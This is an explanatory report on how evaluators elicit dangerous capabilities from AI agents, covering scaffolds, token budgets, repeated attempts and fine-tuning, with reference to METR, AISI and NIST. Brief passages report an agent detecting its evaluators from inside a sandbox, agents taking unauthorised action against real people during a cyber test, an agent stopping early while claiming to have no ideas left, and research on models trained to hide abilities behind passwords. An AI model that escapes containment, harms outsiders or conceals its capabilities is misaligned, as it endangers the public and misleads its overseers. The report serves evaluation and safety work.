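The prompt must explain the tools as well as the task. METR's examples of agent bugs include a prompt that gives the wrong syntax for a tool, because even a very capable model would fail if it followed those instructions. Agents also fail to use tools they have. In one of METR's examples, an agent fetches web pages with a basic download command even though the scaffold includes a browser.

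Tools determine which tasks a model can do. Without a command line, the model has to predict a program's behaviour by reasoning alone, which gets much harder as programs get longer. Scaffolds also need to handle errors. A command that never finishes could use up the whole attempt, so *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) cuts off any command after 20 minutes.

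Context management matters in long tasks because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If the limit is 200,000 tokens and each turn adds 4,000, the conversation reaches the limit after 50 turns. The scaffold then has to drop old material, have the model summarise it, or move it into files. METR lists ways each approach can fail. Shortened output may hide an important detail, a brief summary may omit one, and a long summary may fill the space again. A scaffold that only adds text wastes space when the agent edits files. METR treats most of these failures as tradeoffs.

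A scaffold can also draw several candidate actions at each step and choose one. The benefit depends heavily on how well it chooses. As an invented example, suppose a task takes 20 steps, any bad action ruins it, and each action the model proposes has an independent 90% chance of being good. The model will finish 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of its attempts. If the scaffold draws three candidates at each step and always recognises a good one, the success rate rises to 98%. If it picks a good action only 80% of the time when the candidates include both good and bad actions, the success rate is about 32%.

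Software can choose well among candidate answers when it can test each one, for example by checking whether an input crashes a program. A model that judges its own work may do much worse. The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* reports that most agents could not distinguish the tasks they would complete correctly from those they would fail. This also limits the value of retries, since an agent that cannot check its answers still has to choose one to submit. Several agents that criticise one another might catch more mistakes, but copies of one model may miss the same ones.

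### What each document requires

METR asks for the "best available" scaffolding and tools. At minimum, the model must be able to reason step by step, use a command line and see the output, and manage tasks too long for its context. METR published some baseline agents with its guidelines, but expected AI companies to have much better ones, with more advanced browsing, better use of images, better context management and more computation used to choose each action.

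The minimum excluded some simple set-ups in 2024, but commercial coding agents now have all three features, so nearly the only remaining constraint is that the scaffold be the "best available". It is also unclear to whom the scaffold must be available. A developer can use its internal agents, while an outside evaluator may have only METR's baseline agents or a commercial product.

METR's rule of using the highest-performing version can understate the risk if different scaffolds suit different tasks. In this invented example, two scaffolds have the same average:

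| | Web tasks | Cryptography tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold A | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Scaffold B | 35% | 55% | 45% |
| The better scaffold for each kind of task | 60% | 55% | 57.5% |

An attacker could use scaffold A for web tasks and scaffold B for cryptography. An evaluator can do the same, as long as she chooses the scaffold for each kind of task using the tuning set and not the final scores.

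The AI Security Institute sets no minimum in its protocol post. It lists techniques, including prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, and access to a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet. Its instruction to exhaust prompting techniques is more demanding than METR's minimum, but nobody can follow it literally. Ten techniques that can each be on or off make 1,024 combinations, and trying them all on 50 tasks would take 51,200 runs, so an evaluator has to choose which combinations to try.

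NIST's misuse draft includes the scaffold in its instruction to maximise performance. According to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the benchmark draft treats the scaffold as one setting in the evaluation protocol. Other settings limit the agent's tokens, time and cost, or determine when it should stop working on an open-ended task. The Box Commons, which wants independent certification of agents, praised this part of the draft as thorough.

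This approach has more uses than METR's, since a company choosing a product wants to test the scaffold it will buy. But an evaluator could carefully document a poor scaffold and still understate the model's capabilities. The draft's principle of performance optimization is a reason to look for a better one, though it competes with comparability and cost control. The Network's members leave scaffold design to other texts.

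### The UK institute's work on testing agents

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes the AI Security Institute's methods. Many of its agent tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must find a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system. Software can score these tests by checking the flag. The institute was undecided between narrow tasks like these and larger, more realistic ones. It said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit nearly as much capability as a well-motivated actor would.

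The institute tests in tiers, which makes the choice of scaffold more important. Staff run quick automated tests first, and tailor the elicitation to a model only if those tests suggest a relevant increase in capability. A weak scaffold in the first tier could therefore hide the ability that should trigger the second. The institute listed false negatives in the lower tiers as an open question. A sensible precaution would be to run its best existing scaffold in the first tier, even if nobody has time to adapt it to the new model.

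According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its tasks for autonomous systems cover three areas: skills an AI system would need before it could do something hazardous, simplified AI research and development, and simplified self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers.

*Updates on AISI's work*, the index of the institute's posts, shows how its agent testing has developed. In April 2024, the institute released Inspect, free software for writing and running tests, with support for prompts, tools, conversations and grading by models. Inspect also supports agent scaffolds, so evaluators who use it don't have to write the basic loop themselves. That November, the institute offered a bounty for new tests and scaffolds, which could bring in ideas its staff had missed. In 2025, it released a toolkit for sandboxes.

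A separate post on "long-form tasks" describes a method for evaluating scientific assistants. It is mainly useful here for scoring, and the Network refers evaluators to it for advice on rubrics, which specify what an answer must contain to earn each score.

The institute has also moved towards larger cyber tasks. In 2026, it tested seven models on two simulated computer networks, where an agent must carry out a long sequence of attack steps. A few months later, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step simulations. The choice of scaffold probably matters more in these simulations than in a short capture-the-flag challenge, because in a task with dozens of steps, poor context management can stop an agent long before it reaches the hardest one.

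In July 2025, the institute reported on an international joint exercise to improve methods for testing agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Two government institutes later ran a narrower exercise on agents that handle sensitive data. They agreed on the main features of the scaffold and on the scoring criteria, but each built its own test environment to see whether this changed the findings. This design helps separate the effects of the scaffold from those of the environment, because if the same model gets different scores with the same scaffold, the environments are probably responsible.

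### The risks of giving an agent more tools

The AI Security Institute lists internet access as an elicitation technique, while the Network advises evaluators to disable it where it isn't essential. Both positions are reasonable, because a real attacker has the internet but an agent can also use it to look up the answers to a test. On the 40 capture-the-flag tasks in the Cybench benchmark, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task with an online solution and one in which o3 did. The problem may be worse for benchmarks built from real past faults in open-source software, because the fixes are already public.

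If a task needs only a few specific packages or reference works, the evaluator can install them beforehand and disconnect the agent from the internet. If she wants to measure an ability that includes searching the web, she needs new tasks with no published answers. CAISI suggests that each benchmark should come with standard expectations about what agents may and may not use, which would at least let two evaluators know whether they had run the same test.

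Tools can also make the test dangerous. In April 2026, the institute reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had identified the institute and a human operator from inside a sandbox, despite some countermeasures. Later that year, the institute disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Giving an agent every tool an attacker would have is therefore safe only if the sandbox can contain it, and evaluators may have to choose between a realistic test and one they can contain.

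### How much the scaffold matters

A model may produce no usable result if its scaffold is too weak. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), the same model produced only plans with a weak scaffold but valid policies for selecting data with a strong one.

In June 2026, researchers published an experiment with more detailed measurements. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model produce poems that a judge would score highly. The judge, another copy of Opus 4.6, had hidden preferences that the agent had to learn by submitting poems for scoring. Each score used part of a fixed budget. The researchers used five such judges and repeated every setup several times.

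The researchers first changed the prompt to tell the agent that the task was learnable, that near-perfect scores were possible, and that it should keep looking for quite different ideas. This raised its final score without making it use more of its scoring budget. With GPT-5.5 in place of Opus and a budget of 1,000 scores, adding only the sentence about learnability raised the result from 0.133 to 0.412 on the researchers' scale.

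They also tried four changes to the scaffold, here with a budget of 10,000 scores:

| Method | What the scaffold did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Work-harder loop | Saved each submission and told the agent to keep improving it | In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually claimed to have run out of useful ideas and stopped requesting scores, with over half the budget left on average |
| Submission gate | Told the agent that it could finish only after using 95% of the budget | The agent used nearly all of it, but wasted much of it by scoring old prompts again in large batches |
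| Handoff | At each submission, replaced the agent with a fresh copy that received a summary and all the earlier files | Among the highest scores |
| Frequent summaries | Condensed the conversation every 40,000 tokens | Among the highest scores |

The improved prompt and the handoff together roughly doubled the final score at every budget. A more complicated scaffold, in which a manager agent divided the budget among other agents, did not help, and neither did a long instruction to make a real effort. For this task, context management mattered more than the number of agents or the forcefulness of the prompt.

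The doubling may not apply to other tests. The sentence about learnability gave the agent true information that someone in the real world might not have. An evaluator who plants a flaw in a program can truthfully tell the agent that a flaw exists, but an attacker looking at a stranger's web server can't. The better scaffolds also used about 2.4 times as many tokens as the improved prompt alone when allowed 1,000 scores, so a strict token limit might have reduced the gain. And the researchers seem to have compared the methods on the same five judges they used for their headline result, which probably overstates the winners' results a little.

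The failure of the work-harder loop is still a warning for evaluators who use similar devices, such as the wrapper in *InferenceBench* (2026) that keeps restarting the agent until its time runs out. They can confirm that the agent ran for the full two hours, but they need the transcript to tell whether it did anything useful after the first hour.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) analysed eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. When the scaffold changed, an agent's absolute score became harder to predict from a subset of the tasks, but the ranking of agents stayed stable. A buyer comparing agents may therefore need to test them on only some of the tasks, but an evaluator deciding whether a model is below a danger threshold needs a reliable absolute score.

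### Can anyone check that a scaffold is the best available?

A reviewer can check METR's minimum by reading a few transcripts to see whether the model received the output of its commands and whether it lost track of the task when its context filled up. Transcripts aren't enough to check whether a scaffold is the "best available", because the reviewer would need to know about every scaffold that exists, including those that companies keep private.

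Researchers can also generate new scaffolds automatically. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) describes a search in which a program repeatedly proposes a scaffold based on earlier candidates and their scores, then scores the new one on some tasks. On one benchmark, the researchers used 300 tasks for the search and a separate 300 to score the winners. This method yields only the best scaffold found so far for a given amount of searching, but a reviewer can check that amount. A standard could specify the search program, the number of candidates and the number of tasks, though its writers would have to justify those numbers.

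Another checkable rule would name a few public scaffolds, with version numbers, and require the evaluator's own scaffold to do at least as well on the tuning set. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* shows how to make such a comparison fair. It tested three scaffolds with the same three models and provider, giving each scaffold identical instructions, the same computing environment and two hours per task, in three independent runs. An evaluator would need many tasks, however, because a comparison on 50 would detect only a badly inferior scaffold.

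The named scaffolds would soon go out of date, so the rule also needs a date and a trigger for retesting. The Box Commons criticised NIST's benchmark draft for treating evaluation as a one-time event even though scaffolds and models keep changing. For a model on its own servers, a developer could rerun the tuning set whenever a new public scaffold appears, and repeat the full test if the gain exceeds what its safety margin allowed for.

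The highest-scoring scaffold is the wrong one for some questions. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* distinguishes an open task, which tests whether an agent can discover a method, from a heavily scaffolded one, which tests whether it can carry out and adapt a method that people supplied. The paper proposes reporting results at several levels of help, from an open instruction through a list of skills to a scripted pipeline. The lower levels matter most to an evaluator worried about a model that acts without human direction, while the top level is more relevant to one worried about expert criminals, who can write the pipeline themselves.

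METR also proposes testing the result instead of the scaffold. Evaluators declare that they don't think another team could significantly improve on their score, and ideally another team later tries. A large improvement would show that the first scaffold was inadequate, even if nobody could have identified a better one beforehand. A failure to improve the score is reassuring only to the extent that the second team had enough time, skill and motivation to succeed. A developer that wants to use the second team's result in a release decision would have to bring that team in before release, when time is usually shortest.

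## How much compute, repetition and staff time is enough

The evaluator with the crashing program can put more effort into her test by giving the agent a larger token budget, running more attempts, spending more days on the prompt and scaffold, or asking the developer for more time before release. She can also raise the agent's *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it replies. One kind of effort rarely makes up for another. An agent with 50 million tokens may still fail if its prompt is misleading, and an agent with an excellent prompt may fail if it gets only one short attempt.

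METR is the only body that puts figures on most of these in its guidance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has described its own practice, and the Network mostly leaves the amounts to the evaluator:

| Kind of effort | METR's example protocol | AISI's practice | Network document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Compute worth at least twice the human labour cost of the task | 2.5 million per attempt for its standard cyber measure, up to 100 million for its hardest tests | No figure |
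| Reasoning effort | No figure | High, in its scaling experiments | Set it to suit the purpose and report it |
| Attempts per task | Enough for the 95% interval to clear the threshold | Often five | More than one |
| Staff and money | A small team and a few million dollars | No figure | No figure |
| Calendar time | About a month | A few days to several weeks | No figure |

NIST's misuse draft sets no amounts in its capability recommendations. In its benchmark draft, NIST treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, according to the Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*.

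### METR's compute budget

Under METR's rule, if a task takes a person two hours at $100 an hour, the agent should get at least $400 of compute. Evaluators calculate the compute cost as if the host runs the model efficiently and reuses earlier computation on text the model has already read. They may spend less than the full budget on hard tasks if the model is obviously unlikely to succeed.

METR acknowledged that an agent could be dangerous even at twenty times the cost of a person. It chose twice the cost of a person partly because an agent's failure at that price mostly rules out threats in which agents must compete economically with people. This reasoning doesn't cover an attacker who can't hire experts at any price. METR's other reason was that agents in 2024 generally didn't make good use of much more compute, which is no longer true for some kinds of task.

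METR based its time and cost figures for the whole protocol on what developers could manage, not on how long it takes to find a hidden ability. It thought a month was a reasonable time to pause a release or a larger training run. Its questions and answers give a limit of $2 million per evaluation, so ten evaluations a year would cost up to $20 million. METR feared that a much higher cost would strain the smallest frontier developers.

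### Larger token budgets in cyber tests

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported an experiment on the effect of longer runs. AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each tested models from before and during November 2025 on some of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed the earlier conversation as it grew.

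Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older models gained less. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

The success rates AISI measured rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That would be about 5.4 percentage points per doubling, so gaining another 5.4 points would require doubling the budget again, to 100 million tokens per attempt.

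The runs were still cheap, averaging about $10 at AISI and never reaching $60, though a few of Irregular's hardest challenges approached $100 per run. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost $3,500, much less than the staff would cost. METR's $400 for a two-hour task would pay for six of AISI's most expensive runs.

AISI noted that the study covered only cyber tasks, couldn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, and had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely.

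AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. One-minute tasks took thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks millions, and week-long tasks billions. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. METR's rule avoids much of this problem because its budget grows with the human labour a task would need.

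Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the leading models' estimated time horizon, which AISI defines as the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since AISI had earlier put the longest task in the suite at 12 hours. Lyptus Research found a similar effect with its own tasks. According to The Decoder, the horizon Lyptus measured for GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget went from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

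A low token cap can also hide progress. For models from the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI uses the lower cap because it keeps results comparable and because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. These are good reasons to use the cap for comparing models, but not for showing that a model is safe.

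### Where more tokens help less

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether the effect extends beyond hacking. They ran six models on five other benchmarks, five times per task in each of two conditions. In one condition, the agent learned whether each answer was right. In the other, it learned only that the software had saved its answer. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above what published tests typically use:

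| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
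| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software benchmarks gained little partly because testers already give them large budgets. HealthBench gained little even though its usual budget is tiny.

An agent could submit up to 999 answers, and the researchers counted an attempt as a success if any of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the agent learned whether its answers were right and 8.3 when it didn't. A hacker often gets this feedback by seeing whether an exploit works, but someone who asks a model for expert advice usually can't tell whether the advice is right.

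Other security tests give mixed results. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet substantially raising the limit barely improved its success rate. Running out of tokens therefore doesn't prove that more would have helped. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench rose with spending, but in a test of defensive investigation, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest and cost less than some other models.

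Some apparent gains from longer runs may come from extra attempts. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) describes a test in which agents look for flaws in programs' rules about who may do what. The researchers normally allowed 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. When they raised these limits on ten tasks, eight attempts succeeded, but five of those finished within the old limits. The agents still failed seven of the ten tasks.

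Higher reasoning effort isn't always better either. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per call because others had reported that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam peaks there. The Network says that higher effort generally improves performance, but that the benefit depends on the subject and can be particularly large in advanced mathematics.

### Any success in *k* attempts

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, or about 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. Testers call this measure *pass@k*. An evaluator could truthfully report 5%, 40% or 92% for the same model and task, depending on the number of attempts.

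An evaluator should apply the formula to each task's success rate, not to a benchmark average. A model that always solves 5 tasks in 100 and never solves the rest will score 5% no matter how many attempts it gets at each task.

The measure fits attackers who can practise on their own copy of a target and tell when they have succeeded, but it overstates the danger from attackers who get only one try or need many successes in a row.

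It can also mislead people who need an agent to work every time. The Princeton researchers point out that an agent with a 70% success rate isn't reliable. It has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 17% chance of succeeding all five times. The researchers ran each task five times, partly because one success may be luck. Repeated runs also show whether an agent fails unpredictably or always fails the same tasks, which users could avoid giving it. Lucky successes matter more to a safety evaluator, because an attacker who makes many attempts can also get lucky.

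METR rejected thresholds based on a single success because they are too noisy. If the threshold is at least one success in ten attempts, a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt will cross it 40% of the time, and two teams running the same test will reach opposite verdicts almost half the time. A developer could also rerun the test until the result is favorable.

An evaluator can instead estimate the success rate per attempt and use it to calculate the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once. This takes many attempts when the rate is low. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 straight failures. Showing at the same confidence that an attacker with 50 attempts has less than a 10% chance takes about 1,400, which would cost $14,000 for one task at $10 a run. Most evaluators will have to rely on easier tasks, or on evidence that the model fails for the same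 reason every time.

Evaluators with a fixed budget also have to choose between more attempts and longer ones. AISI ran several models on its simulated networks about 15 times each with up to 10 million tokens, but only 5 times each with up to 100 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget into several shorter attempts worked best for questions that need no tools, and worst for tasks in which the agent builds on its earlier work in a computer environment.

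*CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, points out that readers can't compare a best-of-*k* score with a single-attempt score. For this reason, the Network asks evaluators to document how they combine attempts.

### Repeating a test until the result is clear

METR's rule is to repeat the tests until the 95% confidence interval lies below the danger threshold, or else treat the model as above it. The evaluator has to correct for early stopping because each recalculation is another chance for a misleadingly low score. If a model's true score is exactly at the threshold, a single check has a 2.5% chance of wrongly placing it below. If the evaluator checks after each of five rounds and stops at the first favourable result, the chance is about 7%, and with ten rounds it is about 10%. METR doesn't specify a correction. A simple one is to allow at most five rounds and use a 99% interval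 at each, which keeps the overall chance at or below 2.5%.

METR thought a standard stricter than 95% usually wouldn't help much, because the larger uncertainty is whether the threshold is in the right place. It made an exception for capabilities with a high potential for catastrophe.

Repeated runs do little to reduce the uncertainty in an estimate of generalized accuracy, the success rate on all tasks of a kind. In the earlier example of 50 tasks, some easy and some hopeless, running each task five times instead of once cuts the standard error only from 6.9 points to 5.7, and no number of repeats would bring it below 5.3. Adding tasks would reduce it more.

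Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the need for repetition. METR still saw large differences between runs, and the setting seemed to make agents worse. The Network adds that the way a provider batches requests can also change the answers.

### Time before a release

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute said that independent evaluators often face time pressure, for example when a release is imminent. It gave durations for each of its testing tiers:

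| Tier | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated tests | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| 2 | Elicitation tailored to the model, some expert testing | 1–2 weeks |
| 3 | Full expert testing, possibly uplift studies | Several weeks |

A model whose results triggered every tier in turn could easily need more than a month. The institute asked for "sufficient time" but, unlike some security standards, didn't name a minimum number of days.

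The institute saves time by preregistering its tests, but it can't finish elicitation in advance because staff have to tune prompts and tools on the model itself. A short testing window therefore cuts into elicitation more than into the standard tests. More computers wouldn't solve this, because an evaluator improving a prompt has to see the last result before writing the next version. Benchmark attempts, by contrast, can run in parallel. One full sweep of the benchmark in *Discovery or Memorization?* would take 22 days if the attempts ran one after another.

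The institute was also considering doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the developer will release. It didn't know how similar the two would have to be. In AISI's later results, newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones did, so a proxy could seem safely below a threshold that the final model would cross with the same budget.

### When to stop

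The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget. *CT0* fixed its budget before testing, which prevents a team from adding tokens until it likes the score and lets readers compare models. But a low score may then reflect the budget more than the model's capability.

An evaluator can get scores for several token budgets from one set of long runs. For example, if she allows 50 million tokens, she can also count how many attempts had succeeded by 2.5 million. *Beyond Success Rate* recommends this kind of comparison. It may slightly underestimate success at the smaller budget, since an agent that knew about the tighter limit might have worked faster.

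She could also stop when the score levels off. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the largest budget with the score at half of it:

g = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

Under this rule, the remaining growth is weak if *g* is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points for the last doubling. On AISI's 71 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, one success in the last doubling adds 0.28 points, so two are enough to make a flat curve count as rising. All ten models were still above the limit at 50 million tokens, so an evaluator following the rule could not yet have stopped on these tasks.

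A flat curve can also be misleading, because the agent's scaffold may lose track of its earlier work or a time limit may end its attempts. On one of AISI's simulated networks, the oldest and newest models both levelled off, probably because the oldest couldn't get any further and the newest had already completed most of the steps. AISI is developing "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks as its budget grows.

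Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the token budget is too small for any attempt to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is best for an attacker who wants many cheap successes. An attacker who needs to break into a particular system would pay more, so a safety evaluator shouldn't stop at that budget.

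METR's test is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. Unlike a token curve, which covers only compute, it also covers prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning. But the test depends on judgement, and evaluators can't settle it in advance with a number.

The token results make METR's test easier to apply. If a model's score is still rising at the token cap, another team could predictably improve it by raising the cap, so an evaluator who stopped there has not done enough under METR's guidelines. An evaluator who can't afford larger budgets can report the score as a lower bound and estimate what the model would score with more tokens. For example, a model that scores 20%, 25% and 30% at 12.5, 25 and 50 million tokens would reach about 35% at 100 million if the trend continued. AISI is working on forecasts like this, but evaluators don't yet know how far beyond the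 tested budgets these forecasts are reliable.

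## Whether a protocol should require fine-tuning

Bigger token budgets, extra attempts and better prompts don't change a model's weights. An evaluator who has tried them can still fine-tune the model. In the crashing-program test, she might collect 200 records of skilled people tracing code until they found a crash, and train the model on them for an afternoon. If the model then succeeds on new programs where no prompt had worked, she doesn't know whether the training brought out an ability it already had or taught it a new one.

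### What the documents ask for

METR comes closest to requiring fine-tuning. It sets a minimum of basic training in following instructions, using tools and pursuing a goal. Developers now usually train their commercial models in all three skills before selling them, so an outsider who tests such a model through its normal interface meets this minimum without training anything. The minimum matters more for unfinished models. NIST advises developers to test during training as well as afterwards, and a partly trained model may have had no practice at following instructions or using a command line.

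NIST's draft guidance on misuse lists fine-tuning, along with prompts and scaffolds, as one way to maximise a model's performance, so an evaluator could follow the recommendation without fine-tuning. But NIST's definition of the models it is concerned with includes those that people could easily modify to perform well at dangerous tasks. A developer can't tell whether it has such a model by testing only the unmodified version.

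NIST is less consistent in its appendix on chemical and biological misuse. It says attackers may be able to fine-tune a model on private data, but the improvements it suggests for testers are access to reference material, more computation, and tools.

The Network defines elicitation as "unlocking or enhancing" a model's abilities after training, which could include fine-tuning, but the practices it recommends change only prompts and settings such as temperature and reasoning effort. It also says evaluators have no robust way to avoid unintended refusals, though fine-tuning handles this problem well. The AI Security Institute's list of techniques also focuses on prompts and tools.

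This is realistic for the Network's readers. Outside evaluators can often only query a model and read its answers, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Many of them couldn't follow a rule that required fine-tuning.

### What post-training was worth in 2024

METR published an experiment in 2024 that supports its minimum. It built a series of agents on versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and ran them on 195 tasks in 12 groups, such as fixing faulty servers, writing a small web service, estimating unknown quantities and answering hard science questions. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed. The agents' scores had levelled off by that limit.

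| Agent | Success rate (with 95% interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model in a simple scaffold, with a demonstration in the prompt | 5% (±2) |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training (June 2023 version), in the same simple scaffold | 30% (±6) |
| The same GPT-4 version with METR's own improvements | 38% (±6) |

A base model has learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Post-training teaches it to do that. OpenAI's post-training added 26 percentage points by METR's unrounded figures, about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent.

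METR's own improvements added another 8 points. METR gave the agent tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and looking at images. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a reward model to pick the best. The reward model was a version of GPT-4 that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions. The 8-point gain was not statistically significant. If the two results were independent, a 95% interval for the gain would run from about zero to 16 points.

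METR concluded that a model needs training in instruction following and basic agency before evaluation. It also tentatively suggested that it would be hard to make a model dramatically more capable after competent training of this kind.

The experiment is weak evidence about fine-tuning an already finished model, though, because METR fine-tuned the model that chose between actions but not the one that proposed them. METR also had no access to the weights and used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which could only train on examples and probably adjusted only a small part of the model. Someone with stolen weights would have more options, and METR expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

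Some of METR's choices probably exaggerated the gains. It spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, so the 5% may be too low. It also picked tasks whose difficulty it expected to separate these agents, and for some groups of tasks it first checked that an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo could solve at least one.

The task set was also a poor stand-in for dangerous work. Questions and reasoning puzzles made up 61% of the weight, and two very easy hacking exercises made up 2%. OpenAI had probably already trained its models for tasks like the everyday ones, so there may have been more left to gain on dangerous tasks.

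The result is still useful to developers that test unfinished models. A developer that tested GPT-4 before post-training might have recorded a success rate of 5%, while the version customers used reached 30%.

### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

METR could not say how much of its agents' capability remained unelicited, because nobody knew their full capability. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding a capability in a model themselves and then testing which elicitation techniques recover it.

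In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues studied models that imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover an ability completely, and it could also unlock other abilities hidden behind different passwords.

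Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, still often worked when the researchers could score the model's answers but had no demonstrations. They warned that fine-tuning can be unreliable if nobody can supply good demonstrations, as may happen when the hidden ability exceeds what people can do.

*The Elicitation Game* describes a harder version of this test. The researchers hid abilities behind a password with either the standard method or a new one based on *circuit-breaking*, which disrupts the internal activity behind an unwanted answer. They then compared prompting, fine-tuning and *steering*, which alters a model's internal activity while it answers.

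On the multiple-choice test, prompting recovered the ability in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On the code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability that circuit-breaking had hidden. The paper concludes that combining techniques seems to help, and that evaluators who can fine-tune should prefer it to the other techniques.

The difference between the two tasks should concern evaluators who rely on prompting. A multiple-choice question requires only one letter from the model, while most dangerous abilities involve producing something long, such as working attack code or a laboratory protocol. An evaluator could therefore confirm that her prompts recover the model's full ability on multiple-choice questions, yet miss much of its ability in the tests she cares about.

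Both studies have the same weakness as evidence about ordinary models. The researchers installed the lock by training, so it may be unusually easy to remove by training. A skill that a model picked up from its reading but has never practised could be easier or harder to bring out. The studies show that fine-tuning can find things that prompting misses, but not how often a commercial model has something to find. (A model that deliberately resists training would be a further problem.)

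### Attackers who can train the model

Someone who holds a model's weights can train it on anything. NIST points out that if a developer removes dangerous biology from a model's training data, a thief could fine-tune the model on the missing material. If the developer tested the model only by prompting it, the model would fail questions about that material, and the developer would overestimate how much protection the filtering gave.

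Attackers can sometimes fine-tune a model without stealing it, because some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. Customers upload examples and receive their own version of the model. Charnock and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. NIST advises developers to consider when such a service is appropriate, because customers could use it to train a model on dangerous tasks or to make it refuse less often.

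OpenAI took the threat of fine-tuning seriously when it prepared to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025. Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Playing the attacker, they tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in two areas:

- For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser.
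- For hacking, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges in an environment where it could write and run code.

The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" danger level in both areas. It may have slightly increased what people could do in biology with open models, but it didn't substantially advance what open models could do overall. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

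This test is much more demanding than anything in the written guidance, and it uses a measurement in place of an argument about what attackers might do. Interpreting the results still requires judgement. The comparison with o3 relies on OpenAI's own estimate of o3, so if the company had under-elicited o3, the error would carry over to gpt-oss. The comparison with other open models shows only the marginal risk, and neither comparison accounts for training methods developed after the release.

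### Revealing an ability or adding one

One objection to fine-tuning is that a model can learn almost anything with enough training data. If an evaluator trains a model on a dangerous task and then finds that it can do the task, she may have measured what the training added rather than what the model could already do.

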